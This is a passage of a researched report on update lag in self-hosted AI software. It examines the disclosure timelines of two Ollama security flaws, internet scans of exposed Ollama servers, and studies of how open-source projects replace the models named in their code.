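Access was restored less uniformly than it was withdrawn. Some US organisations had government approval to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, while its other users were still waiting at the end of the month. Anthropic's direct customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry did not. Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

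## Case reports of two security flaws in Ollama

The maintainers of Ollama cannot withdraw the copies people have installed, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in one evening. Ollama's maintainers fixed two security flaws, one in May 2024 and one in February 2026, and enough dated records exist to trace each fix from the first report onwards. Both flaws were in the serving software, not in any model's weights.

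The risk from an old copy of Ollama depends on who can reach it. After an ordinary installation, it answers only programs on the same machine. But *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) reports that many operators change a setting so that colleagues or other servers can share it. The version for Docker, a system for running ready-made software packages called images, is open to the network by default. Ollama doesn't ask for a password, and without a firewall or some other barrier it becomes an exposed server, one that strangers can reach over the internet.

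### Probllama: a fix in three days

The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-37032, let an attacker who could reach an Ollama server overwrite its files and, in some set-ups, take it over. The cloud security company Wiz found the flaw and named it Probllama. According to the timeline in *Probllama*, Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May, and Ollama's maintainers wrote a fix in about four hours. They released it in version 0.1.34 on 8 May. Wiz published the details on 24 June, 47 days after the fix was released.

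SiliconANGLE's *Ollama addresses remote execution flaw following Wiz discovery* (2024) suggested that big technology companies should learn from Ollama. It was praising how quickly Ollama repaired the flaw, since the update lag began only on 8 May.

Wiz reported that on 10 June, a month after the fix, a large number of exposed servers still ran a vulnerable version, but it did not say how many. Its scan found over 1,000 exposed servers, a count that includes both patched and vulnerable ones.

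LeakIX, a service that searches the internet for exposed systems, counted vulnerable Ollama servers in February 2026, 21 months after the fix. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reports 12,269 exposed servers, of which roughly 1,000, or about 8%, were running versions with the Probllama flaw. Versions that old were unusual even among outdated servers. In a sample of 4,400 servers described in Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible*, the five most common versions were all outdated but newer than 0.1.34.

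### Whether the same servers stayed unpatched

These reports do not show that a thousand servers vulnerable in 2024 were still vulnerable in 2026. Wiz never counted a thousand vulnerable servers, and even if it had, the two totals could consist of entirely different machines.

Some of the servers LeakIX found may have been new installations of old software. A company can save an image containing Ollama and start another copy whenever it needs more capacity. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* warns that outdated images spread vulnerable software in this way. A server that first went online in January 2026 could have been running a version from April 2024.

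Scanners also differ in what they find. Cisco's security researchers found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the same query returned over 25,000 in April 2026, and part of the increase probably came from improvements to Shodan. Some "servers" are decoys that security researchers put online to record attacks, and showing an old version number helps them attract attackers.

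The growth of the exposed population matters most, because it changes how to interpret LeakIX's 8%. Someone who first installed Ollama in 2025 would normally have got a version that already contained the fix, so they had no need to update. These people may account for most of the other 92%. Measuring how many operators applied the fix would require looking only at servers that had a vulnerable version on 8 May 2024.

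Suppose there were 2,000 of those. If LeakIX's 1,000 were all left over from that group, half of the group had still not updated 21 months later. If only 100 were left over and the other 900 came from old images, 5% of the group had not updated. Both possibilities fit the published counts.

Deciding between them would require following individual machines, and internet addresses don't identify machines reliably. A third of the servers LeakIX found were on the networks of AWS, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo, hosting companies whose customers can delete a server at any time. The server's address may then pass to somebody else.

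There is better evidence that some operators leave individual servers unattended. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of 7,675 exposed Ollama servers (55%), mostly models with telltale names in the server's model list. Some of these signs dated from June, so for five months nobody had noticed or removed them.

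The traces on 55 servers resembled the Probllama technique. Attackers were apparently still trying something like it two and a half years after the fix, although the traces don't show that it worked. Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers were running. If it had, a second scan for the same traces could have shown which of those servers had been updated between the scans.

### Bleeding Llama: a fix without a label

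The 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-7482, let a stranger copy the contents of an Ollama server's memory, which could include users' conversations and the keys to other services. The data security company Cyera found it. These are the main dates in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), with other sources added where they differ:

- **2 February:** Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama. Eleven days later it asked for an acknowledgement.
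- **25 February:** Ollama's maintainers replied with a fix, which Cyera checked and approved. They asked Cyera to apply for the CVE identifier itself. Version 0.17.1, which contains the fix, came out that day or, according to Hartmann, the day before.
- **26 February:** Cyera warned Ollama that users would not see the urgency unless it labelled the release as a security fix. It also suggested a quicker way to get an identifier, through GitHub, the site where Ollama's maintainers publish their code.
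- **2 March:** Cyera applied to MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs the CVE system. It asked again on 26 March.
- **26 April:** With nothing resolved, Cyera turned to Echo, a company that can also assign identifiers. Echo did so two days later.
- **1 May:** Echo published the CVE, by Cyera's account. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), has a publication date of 4 May.
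- **2 May:** Cyera published its technical report. A shorter Cyera advisory for a wider audience followed on 5 May.

Some of these dates are unreliable. Cyera's timeline also lists 29 February 2026, a day that did not exist. But an error of a few days would make little difference, because by any version of the dates, the fix was available more than nine weeks before the flaw had a public identifier. Indusface puts the gap at nearly three months, which is closer to the time between Cyera's first report and publication.

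If the fix came out on 25 February and the CVE on 1 May, the gap was 65 days, and Cyera spent 55 of them waiting for MITRE. The timeline comes only from Cyera, and MITRE may have had reasons for the delay. Ollama's maintainers could have added the missing label to their own release notes without waiting for anyone.

### How the missing label delayed notice

The release notes for version 0.17.1 on GitHub (2026) list six changes, none of them about security. They include support for the Nemotron family of models, better use of memory in one of Ollama's engines, web search in the desktop app, and a setting for turning off automatic downloads of updates. Somebody running Llama on a Linux server could have read the whole list and reasonably decided to skip the release.

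Larger organisations use scanners rather than relying on release notes. The scanners compare installed software with a database of known flaws, and the CVE identifier links a flaw to the affected versions. Hartmann points out that a scanner relying on these records could not detect the flaw before the CVE was published. His company, Mondoo, sells a product that tracks installed software, so he has an interest in showing the limits of CVE lists, but the dates support his point.

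Alerts began to appear soon after publication. On 8 May Renovate, a program that proposes updates to software projects, opened a GitHub request marked "security" for a project that had built Ollama 0.3.6 into its own code. The request proposed moving to 0.17.1, but Ollama had by then reached 0.23.2, so the project would still have been well behind after accepting it. By 11 May the scanner company Qualys had published *Ollama Heap Out-of-bounds Read Vulnerability Leads to Remote Process Memory Leak (CVE-2026-7482)* (2026), telling customers which of its checks would find the flaw.

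Suppose a hypothetical company installs every critical fix within 14 days of an alert. If the CVE had been published with the fix on 25 February, the company would have updated by 11 March. If its scanner raised the alert on 4 May, the date of the official record, the company would have had until 18 May. Its maximum lag would grow from 14 days to 82, even though its staff worked just as fast.

The delay would not have affected everyone this way. A team that updates all its software on the first of each month would have had the fix by 1 March without knowing about it. Ollama's desktop apps for macOS and Windows download updates automatically, so many laptop owners needed no warning either. They were also in little danger if only their own machine could reach Ollama. A label mattered most to people running shared servers, where updating Ollama usually takes a deliberate step.

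No published figures compare how quickly people installed Ollama 0.17.1 and a release labelled as a security update. The argument that the missing label slowed adoption is therefore based on how alerts work, and the size of any delay is unknown.

A security label with no technical detail would have helped operators a great deal and given attackers little that was not already in Ollama's public code. The case for fixing a flaw quietly is that a label can direct attackers to it before all operators have updated. But an attacker who follows changes to Ollama's code could have guessed the purpose of this fix from its title, "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", while an operator who read only the release notes could not have.

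The silence may have done little harm. When the CVE came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks using the flaw. A standard forecasting system put the chance of attacks in the following 30 days at about 0.1%, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). This is only weak reassurance because an attack leaves no error in Ollama's logs, as Indusface points out, so victims might never have found out.

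Even operators who knew about the fix had good reason to test the update before deploying it. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 0.17.1 as the only fix and every earlier version as vulnerable. Anyone on an older version therefore had to accept all the changes in between. Version 0.15.5, for example, began setting the default amount of text a model can handle at once according to the machine's graphics memory. With at least 48 gibibytes, the new default was 262,144 tokens, the word fragments that models process. An update made only for security could thus change how much memory a working application used.

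### The figure of 300,000 servers

Most reports on Bleeding Llama mentioned 300,000 servers. The figure is Cyera's estimate of how many Ollama servers strangers can reach over the internet, whatever their version. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* described that many deployments as "prone to" theft, and many readers will have wrongly understood this to mean that somebody had found 300,000 unpatched servers.

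Cyera encouraged the mistake of counting every exposed server as vulnerable by writing that the flaw was "immediately and broadly exploitable" because about 300,000 servers were exposed. Some of those servers must already have had version 0.17.1 or later, which had been available for more than two months. The number at risk would have been about 270,000 if 90% were on older versions, or 120,000 if 40% were.

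The share of servers without the fix was probably high. Only about 7% of the servers in Malware Patrol's sample had the latest stable release, and the notes for 0.17.1 gave operators no reason to update quickly. But a server could be several releases behind in May 2026 and still have the fix. The total number of exposed servers is also uncertain. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports another estimate, by SentinelLABS and Censys, of 175,000.

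None of the advisories from May includes a later count of unpatched servers, which would settle the question. Rapid7 scanned servers in November but did not know which versions they were running, so it could not count the unpatched ones.

The share has probably fallen since May, largely for reasons other than the warnings. According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), Ollama had reached version 0.40.17 by 21 November. Anyone who updated to run a model released that summer also got the fix for Bleeding Llama, perhaps without having heard of the flaw.

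### The two cases compared

| | Probllama | Bleeding Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Ollama | 5 May 2024 | 2 February 2026 |
| Release with the fix | 8 May 2024 | 25 February 2026 |
| Repair time | 3 days | 23 days |
| Technical details published | 24 June 2024 | 2 May 2026 |
| Time from fix to details | 47 days | 66 days |
| Exposed servers known to be vulnerable later | Roughly 1,000 of 12,269 after 21 months | No count |

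Ollama repaired Probllama almost eight times as fast as Bleeding Llama, but a quick repair does not guarantee that operators will use the repaired version. The thousand servers LeakIX found in the Probllama case were running software that had been unsafe for 21 months, whether they were leftovers or new installations. That is far longer than the 20-day difference between the two repair times. We cannot conclude that people updated more slowly in one case than in the other, because there is no count for either case of the servers that needed the update on release day.

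An update would not have made those servers safe. Ollama still has no built-in login, so strangers can use or copy the models on an exposed server even if its software is up to date. LeakIX blames the maintainers, who have rejected several proposals to add one. The maintainers say operators should put a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting. That works, but the 12,269 servers LeakIX found had no such check.

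Customers of a hosted service would have had nothing to install, even if they had pinned an old model. The flaw would have been gone for all of them once the provider had fixed all its machines, so no customer would still have been exposed 21 months later.

But the provider has to hear about the fix first. A small hosting company that used Ollama would have read the same six lines in February as everyone else and waited for the same CVE. Until it updated, its customers would have been using the old version with no way to tell. A single flaw could also have exposed many customers' conversations at once, whereas a stranger could not reach a private server behind a firewall, even if it ran an old version.

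The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported in November that attackers had stolen customers' prompts from three companies that host models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, stopped using all three. The affected customers could not have prevented the theft by updating their own software.

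## Internet scans of running servers

The LeakIX and Rapid7 counts in the Ollama cases came from internet scans. Researchers can also use such scans to find out how old a server's software and models are, whether or not either has a known flaw. Scans give direct evidence about running copies, but only on servers exposed to the internet.

### How a scan reads a server

Programs on a networked machine listen on numbered ports, and Ollama's default is 11434. A scanner sends a short request to that port at many addresses and checks the replies for text that identifies Ollama, such as "Ollama is running". Many researchers instead search the records of companies that scan continuously, such as Shodan, Censys or FOFA, and then contact the listed servers themselves. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used this method.

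Searching a single port misses many servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers all 65,535 ports and reports that over 25% of exposed Ollama servers were not on 11434, Ollama's default port. Looser searches can mistake other programs for Ollama. Cisco's team treated the name of a Python web server, Uvicorn, as a further sign of Ollama. Ollama's own server is written in Go, so that name may instead come from a program that relays requests to Ollama or imitates it.

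Three further requests return the software version, the list of stored models and the list of models currently in memory. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real model list, which gives each model's name, size, digest (a code calculated from its contents) and the date it last changed on that server. One entry is `llama3.1:8b`, dated 10 April 2025. Llama 3.2 had been out for more than six months by then, so the owner apparently installed the older model after its successor was released.

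Many servers don't answer the version request. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the same study, found the version number of only 9 of 384 sampled Ollama servers (2.3%). For the published version, the team contacted all 155,423 Ollama servers that FOFA had listed, and 22,503 (14.5%) gave a version number.

The later figure is better because the team had discovered that many replies were identical templates with no real content. Removing these cut the response rate in a test sample from 35% to 15%. Other results changed even more. The share of servers that listed their models fell from 75% in the early version to 4.5% in the full probe.

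Some of the servers that gave no version had probably shut down or moved to another address. Only 7,001 servers listed their models, although an ordinary Ollama server gives both its version and its model list without a password. At least 15,500 servers therefore gave a version but no model list, and some of these may have been decoys or had a filter in front of them. Hou and colleagues count the version replies but don't report which versions they found, so the largest collection of version numbers can't be used to work out how old the servers' software was.

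### How old the software was

The best published breakdown comes from Malware Patrol, which took a sample of 4,400 from more than 14,000 exposed Ollama servers. The table lists the five most common versions, newest first:

| Ollama version | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| 0.9.0 | 7.0% |
| 0.5.12 | 5.8% |
| 0.5.11 | 7.4% |
| 0.5.10 | 11.5% |
| 0.5.7 | 13% |

Malware Patrol gives no scan date, but some servers ran version 0.9.0, so the scan took place after that version's release around the end of May 2025. Malware Patrol says that about 7% of servers had the latest stable release, which matches the share for 0.9.0. If 0.9.0 was the latest, the scan was probably over by 14 June, the date on the 0.9.1 files at the download site SourceForge (2025).

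The four older versions in the table all predate 0.5.13. A listing in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v.0.5.13*, for a modified copy of Ollama, dates that release to about March 2025. Allowing for rounding, 0.5.13 was out by the middle of that month. Servers on the four older versions, 37.7% of the sample, were therefore at least 11 weeks behind at the end of May, and further behind if the scan was later than it seems.

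The lag for 0.5.7 was longer, because several newer versions came out before 0.5.13. A software catalogue hosted by NixNet (2025) moved to 0.5.7 on 19 January, so that version was at least 19 weeks old when Malware Patrol found it. The lag was somewhat shorter than the software's age, because it is counted from the release of the next version.

The large share of servers on 0.5.7 may reflect a rush of new users. DeepSeek released R1, the most common model in the sample, in January 2025, when 0.5.7 was the current version of Ollama. Many people may have installed Ollama to try R1 and never updated it. The share on 0.5.7 would then depend on both how many people installed Ollama that month and how few of them updated it, and a single scan isn't enough to separate the two effects.

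The 7% on the latest release sounds worse than it is, because Ollama's maintainers release new versions so often. According to Releasebot, version 0.40.13 came out on 29 October 2026 and 0.40.17, four releases later, on 21 November. Even someone who updated on the first of every month would have installed 0.40.13 on 1 November and been out of date from 3 November until their next update. A scan during that period would have counted them among the 93%. The share of servers more than 90 days behind would be more informative.

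Later scans don't form a trend with Malware Patrol's figures. In July 2025, *Vulnerable Ollama instances* (Acherir and Frederic, 2025) found 74 of 1,000 sampled servers (7.4%) running version 0.3.14 or older. In February 2026, LeakIX found about 8% running versions older than 0.1.34. The share was slightly higher in the second scan, even though it was seven months later and counted only much older versions. If both scans had sampled the same population, this could happen only if many people had been setting up new servers with very old software. More likely, the two scans reached different sets of servers.

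### How old the models were

Malware Patrol also listed the most common models. The shares add up to more than 100% because one server can store several models. The last column compares each model with later releases from the same developer up to mid-June 2025.

| Model | Share of sample | Newer release from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| `deepseek-r1:1.5b` | 38.1% | None in this size |
| `deepseek-r1`, 7b to 70b | 33% | None in the listed sizes (7b, 14b, 32b, 70b) |
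| `llama3.2:3b-instruct-q5_K_M` | 24.7% | Newer Llama models, all far larger |
| `nomic-embed-text:latest` | 23.6% | A second version, under a separate name |
| `bge-m3:latest` | 15.2% | No direct successor |
| `smollm2:135m` | 13% | None |

Most of these servers had no newer edition of their model to install, so their weights could be nearly current even when their software was months out of date. DeepSeek's May 2025 update, for instance, did not include any of the sizes in the table. The clearest exception is nomic-embed-text, which has a newer version. It turns documents into lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning. Numbers from the old and new versions aren't comparable, so anyone who switches has to process their whole collection again, which is a good reason to stay with the old version.

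One entry in the table looks suspicious. About a quarter of the servers had the same 3-billion-weight Llama model in a "q5" format, which stores each weight in roughly five bits instead of the usual four. A thousand operators might have followed the same tutorial, but one company could also have set up many of these servers, perhaps as decoys.

In April 2026, insecurestack sampled 254 servers in the European Union. The two most common models, `llama3.2:3b` and `smollm2:135m`, were both from 2024. The third most common, `glm-4.7-flash`, was only a few months old.

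### The SentinelLABS and Censys study

The largest study of what exposed servers store is *Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelLABS with Censys. It recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines identified by internet address) in repeated scans over 293 days. Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared exactly once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

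Llama ranked first among model families, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days on which each host appeared. This agreement between counting methods doesn't show whether people kept the same models all year. SentinelLABS also reports that the rankings stayed stable as the number of hosts grew, but it gives no monthly figures.

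Even a stable monthly ranking would be weak evidence of the weights' age, because Ollama's family labels describe a model's design. Hou and colleagues' list labels Llama 3.1 as "llama". Llama 2 from 2023 and Llama 3.2 from 2024 have the same label, so an owner could switch from one to the other without changing the ranking. The label "qwen2" likewise covers Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and several of the small DeepSeek-R1 models, which DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5.

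The "Gemma2" label is more useful because Google's next generation, Gemma 3, has its own label. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, around the time the study began, so Gemma2's third place suggests that many servers still stored a model with a direct successor. The ranking doesn't show how many of those servers also stored Gemma 3.

Many servers probably stored old and new models together. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four in September through December. If owners had deleted an old model whenever they installed a new one, the number would have stayed the same. But some of the servers observed in December were different from those in March, and strangers can add models to an exposed server, so the rise doesn't prove that individual owners were keeping old models as they added new ones.

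A server may also store models that nobody uses. Only 8–12% of the servers in insecurestack's sample had a model in memory when checked, and 214 of Cisco's 1,139 servers (19%) were running models that answered requests. These shares understate use because Ollama normally removes a model from memory after five idle minutes, so a server that gets one question every morning would nearly always appear inactive. A few checks of a server's memory therefore give a rough idea of which of its stored models it runs.

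### Who is missing and who counts twice

Exposed servers are a small and unusual part of self-hosting. Scans miss laptops used only by their owners and company servers behind firewalls. The servers they find tend to belong to people who skipped basic precautions. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login step. People who don't require a login may well neglect updates too, in which case scans overstate the update lag of self-hosted software as a whole.

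Private servers aren't necessarily up to date, though. Their owners have less reason to update quickly because strangers can't reach the servers, and large organisations may have to approve each version first. Repo1's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.12.3* shows that the US Defense Department's software catalogue still had Ollama 0.9.0 when 0.12.3 came out. The notes for 0.12.3 list a model whose name carries the date 5 September, so the catalogue was at least 83 days behind, counting from the date of the files for 0.9.1. An internet scan would not have found this lag. Nobody knows whether exposed servers are further behind than private ones on average, so the scan figures can't be reliably adjusted to represent all self-hosted software.

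The evidence is also nearly all about Ollama. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 exposed servers running vLLM, which is more common in professional settings, but only 19 answered any of the team's requests.

Decoys distort the figures further. Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. Over half were on a single Amazon network, and more than 70% of the hosts there appeared to run at least 49 services each, which no normal server does. After Censys removed hosts with more than 45 services, 10,600 were left. Malware Patrol doesn't mention a similar filter. If half of its 4,400 servers had been decoys showing old version numbers, the share of real servers on the latest release would have been 14% instead of 7%.

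The number of Ollama servers found depends heavily on the method, and also on the length of observation. Acherir and Frederic used Shodan to estimate that there were about 271,000 servers in July 2025, while Cisco's tool found 1,139 through Shodan two months later. Censys saw 21,100 hosts in one day, and its joint study with SentinelLABS counted 175,108 by combining observations from 293 days.

Adding up hosts across days also counts some machines more than once. According to SentinelLABS, 56% of the hosts were on telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers, which often change their customers' addresses. One home computer could therefore be counted as ten hosts, each seen briefly. Counting observations instead creates a different bias, because the result mostly describes the 13% of hosts that stay online. If people neglect to update long-running servers, the share of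 old versions will be higher when calculated from observations than from hosts.

### A scan that would measure lag

To measure lag, researchers would have to follow the same servers through a release. On the day a new version came out, they would list every server running the previous one, remove the likely decoys, and query the rest daily for their version numbers. The first date a server returned a newer version number would give its lag to within a day.

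Server addresses change, so researchers would also need the model list to recognise a server. Few servers have the same set of digests and dates, so if a server vanished from one address and one with an identical list appeared at another the next day, they would probably be the same machine. Servers made from the same template would be harder to tell apart.

Some servers would disappear before anyone saw them update. Discarding them would bias the result, and so would assuming that they never updated. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each server only for as long as researchers can see it. For each period *i*, it takes the number of servers that updated, *u*, and the number still in view on the old version at the start, *n*, and multiplies the shares that did not update:

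share still on old version = (1 − *u*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *u*₂/*n*₂) × …

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 servers. In the first month 200 update, and at the end of that month another 300 disappear from the scans. Of the 500 left, 100 update in the second month. The estimated share still on the old version after two months is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Discarding the missing servers would give 57%, and assuming that they never updated would give 70%. The method relies on the missing servers updating at the same rate as the rest. They may not, since an owner who has just put a server behind a firewall is probably also more likely to install updates.

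The same scan could measure update lag in model weights. Researchers would compare the digest of each stored model with the current digest for the same name in Ollama's library. A mismatch would show that the owner hadn't pulled the latest edition. Researchers would have to look separately for successors released under other names. To find out whether an owner had switched to a successor or only added it, they would also have to check several times a day which models were in memory.

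Much of this is feasible with existing scanning systems. SentinelLABS and Censys saw about 23,000 hosts more than 100 times each, and 5,000 capable hosts were online 87% of the time on average. Daily version numbers from those hosts would have covered dozens of Ollama releases. Comparing releases that carried a security label with those that didn't would show whether the missing label on the Bleeding Llama fix made a difference. The results would apply only to exposed servers, so researchers would need volunteers to report versions from private machines.

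## Studies of code and model repositories

Internet scans can list the models on an exposed server, but they rarely show when the owner replaced one model with another. Source code can show such changes, because a program that uses a downloaded model usually has a line naming it, and sites such as GitHub keep every earlier version of that line. However, the code only shows which model a project's developers chose, not which copy anyone is running.

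### How often projects change their models

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that load models from Hugging Face. In June and July 2025 they searched GitHub for 355 code patterns that load a model and found 239,586 candidate projects. They kept Python projects that had some following, were still active and published numbered releases fairly regularly.

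For each release, the researchers' software listed every model name in the code and how often it appeared. Suppose release 1.1 loads model A twice and model B once, while release 1.2 loads A, B and C once each. The comparison records one removal (A) and one addition (C). If both changes happened in the same file and commit, the researchers checked whether the developer had meant to replace A with C. If so, they recorded a migration.

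The researchers started counting at the first release that used a model, which left 2,814 pairs of successive releases from 310 projects. Some projects maintain two series of releases side by side, such as 1.x and 2.x. The study treats each series as a separate "release line", for a total of 451. For comparison, the researchers also tracked the ordinary libraries (packages of ready-made code) that the same projects depend on.

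| Measure | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with at least one change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Number of changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Additions, as a share of changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Migrations | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not detectable | 38.9% |
| Release lines with at least one migration | 5.1% | 7.3% |

Developers made 1,263 model additions and 44 migrations. The migrations occurred in 25 of the 2,814 release pairs (0.9%). Banyongrakkul and colleagues conclude that models accumulate in a project, whereas developers routinely update or remove libraries.

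The first row of the table makes the contrast look larger than it is. A project typically depends on many libraries and few models, so at least one library is more likely to change between releases than at least one model, even if each library changes no more often than each model. The study doesn't give a rate per library or per model.

The additions also include cases where a project began using a model it already had in another part of its code. Stanza, the model with the second-most additions, appeared in only two release lines. The model with the most additions was `bert-base-uncased`, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, with 86 across 34 release lines. At least one project wanted it only for its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. A tokenizer works without the model's weights, so not every addition means that developers chose to run an outdated model.

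The paper's summary also says that projects typically double their number of models, but this is true only of the 85 release lines that grew (19% of the total). Over half of the lines (234) had no model change, but they had not necessarily fallen behind. The average line had about seven releases, which a project releasing weekly would publish in under two months. The study counts releases rather than days, so it can't measure update lag.

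### Why developers changed models

Developers recorded a reason for 328 of the 1,426 changes. Some changes had more than one reason, so the shares below add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Documented reason | Changes | Share of the 328 |
|---|---|---|
| To add new functions | 120 | 36.6% |
| To test or evaluate models and the code around them | 107 | 32.6% |
| To save time, memory or computing power | 43 | 13.1% |
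| Because of upstream changes or retirement | 39 | 11.9% |
| To fill gaps in how the project processes data | 33 | 10.1% |

"Upstream" refers to the models and libraries that a project depends on. Of the 39 changes in this group, 13 dealt with incompatible software, 12 with the retirement of a model or function, and 3 with new terms of use. The other 11, only 3.4% of all explained changes, were responses to an upstream update. In one of these, a project removed an older image model because it performed badly with a new version of the Transformers library, so not all 11 were about newer models.

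Developers' stated reasons for changing a model do not include security, either as a main theme or as one of the 20 narrower ones. Security may still have played a part, since developers gave no reason for 77% of the changes. They rarely mentioned it for libraries either. Of 420 sampled library changes, 60 had a stated reason, and 3 of those concerned security or policy. But a security scanner can flag an old library, while a developer whose project names an old model will usually get no warning.

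Many models in the testing group never answer a user's question. One project, for example, added several multilingual models to check that its software could split up text in nine African languages. An old model can be adequate for a test, and replacing it could make the results harder to compare.

Some of the 44 migrations were not updates. Developers explained 29 of them, and 17 of those were meant to save computing resources. One project replaced OpenAI's speech recognition model `whisper-small` with the smaller `whisper-tiny` to use less disk space. We can't tell from this change whether the project keeps up with new models.

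The method probably also missed some migrations. If a developer added a new model in March and deleted the old one in April, the study would record an addition and a removal rather than a replacement. The 5.1% therefore covers only replacements that were easy to recognise, and some of those had nothing to do with newer versions.

### Updates that leave the name unchanged

The study's biggest limitation concerns new files published under an existing model name, which Banyongrakkul and colleagues acknowledge are "effectively invisible" to their method. A project that uses Hugging Face's default loading behaviour can receive corrected weights the next time it starts, without anyone editing the code.

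*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular projects as they stood in February 2024 and found that only 47 (12%) specified a version of any model. The sample included projects that use PyTorch Hub, another site for sharing models, so the figure doesn't describe Hugging Face alone. It suggests that few public projects deliberately pin a model version, and that most could therefore receive corrections published under the same model name. Counting model names would miss those corrections and make projects look less up to date than they are.

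A project must change its code to switch to a successor model with a new name, and Banyongrakkul's method should be able to detect that change. However, of the 539 different models in the sample, only 86 had any sign of a version in their names, and only four model families appeared in more than one version. The study therefore had few chances to observe projects moving from version 1 to version 2 of the same model.

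The search also misses models that users select outside the code, such as in a settings file or when they start the program. In Yasmin's sample, 236 projects (59%) named their models only in source code, where this kind of search can find them. Another 55 (14%) named at least some in configuration files.

A project's code can accumulate models even if people stop using the old ones. Yasmin and colleagues found that 149 of the 401 projects (37%) included models that could replace one another. If a photo editor offered three models for removing backgrounds and its developers added a fourth, the code would be the same whether every user switched to the new one or nobody did.

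Yasmin's study gives a rough idea of how old the named models were. The 401 projects used 381 different models, and 64% of those dated from 2019 to 2022, so they were over a year old when the researchers collected the code. The 64% figure counts each model once, regardless of how many projects used it. The researchers also selected projects by popularity rather than recent activity, so some may be finished research projects that should keep their original model.

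### A planned study of how long models stay in code

A study that followed each model over time would give a better answer. Koohjani and Costa (2025) proposed one in *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models in Open-Source Software* and presented the plan at a conference on software repositories that April. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

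They planned to go through every commit to several hundred popular projects from July 2022 to December 2024 and record when each model entered and left the code. To account for models that were still in the code when the study ended, they would then apply the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the same method used for servers that disappear from a scan.

Their results would describe how long projects keep a model, which isn't the same as update lag. For example, a project that adopted Meta's Llama 2 in August 2023 and replaced it in October 2024 would have kept it for 14 months. But its update lag would be only six months, because the successor, Llama 3, came out in April 2024. Converting one measure into the other would require deciding what counts as each model's successor and finding that successor's release date.

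The plan's definition of an update would also need splitting, because it covers any replacement within the same model family. Switching from Llama 3 to a quantised copy of Llama 3 counts as an update, although it saves memory without giving the user a newer model.

### Whether users can tell that a newer version exists

Before updating a model, a user has to learn that a newer version exists, and the model's name is often the most visible clue. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) analysed 52,227 language models that were on Hugging Face in March 2024. Only 3,471 of the names (6.6%) contained a version number.

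The true share is somewhat higher, because the researchers searched only for the letter "v" followed by a number. This search finds "v2" and "v1.1" but misses `Llama-2-7b`, where the "2" also marks a generation. Still, names without any number are common. In a sample of 384 names that the researchers read manually, the most frequent pattern was a single invented word, such as `ScandiBERT`.

Version numbers also indicate little about the size of an update. In ordinary software, many developers follow semantic versioning, in which a move from 1.0 to 2.0 means that other programs may stop working with the new version, while a move from 1.0 to 1.1 means that they should keep working. On Hugging Face, Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of changes in whole-number versions and in decimal ones. An organisation therefore can't use the number to decide how much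 testing a new model needs.

Publishers also often put each version in a separate repository, which the automatic check doesn't cover. The researchers also list missing versions as a problem. If a publisher's page shows v1 and v3 but no v2, a visitor can't tell whether the publisher kept v2 private, gave it another name or removed it because of a fault. In the last case, people still running v2 would have good reason to want an explanation.

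Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *I see models being a whole other thing* that some model names are inaccurate or misleading, and they built a tool to make names more consistent.

The files published under a model's name can change. Ajibode's team counted about 1.28 million file changes in the 52,227 repositories, and 524,419 of them (40.87%) affected weight files, according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract seems to present 40.87% as the share of weight changes that names and documentation failed to reflect, and Koohjani and Costa repeat it in that form.

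The researchers compare the 524,419 weight changes with the 3,471 version numbers and conclude that publishers label very few of their updates. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates how many updates go unlabeled. A large model's weights are split across several files, so one new version can count as many changes, and the total may include files uploaded for the first time.

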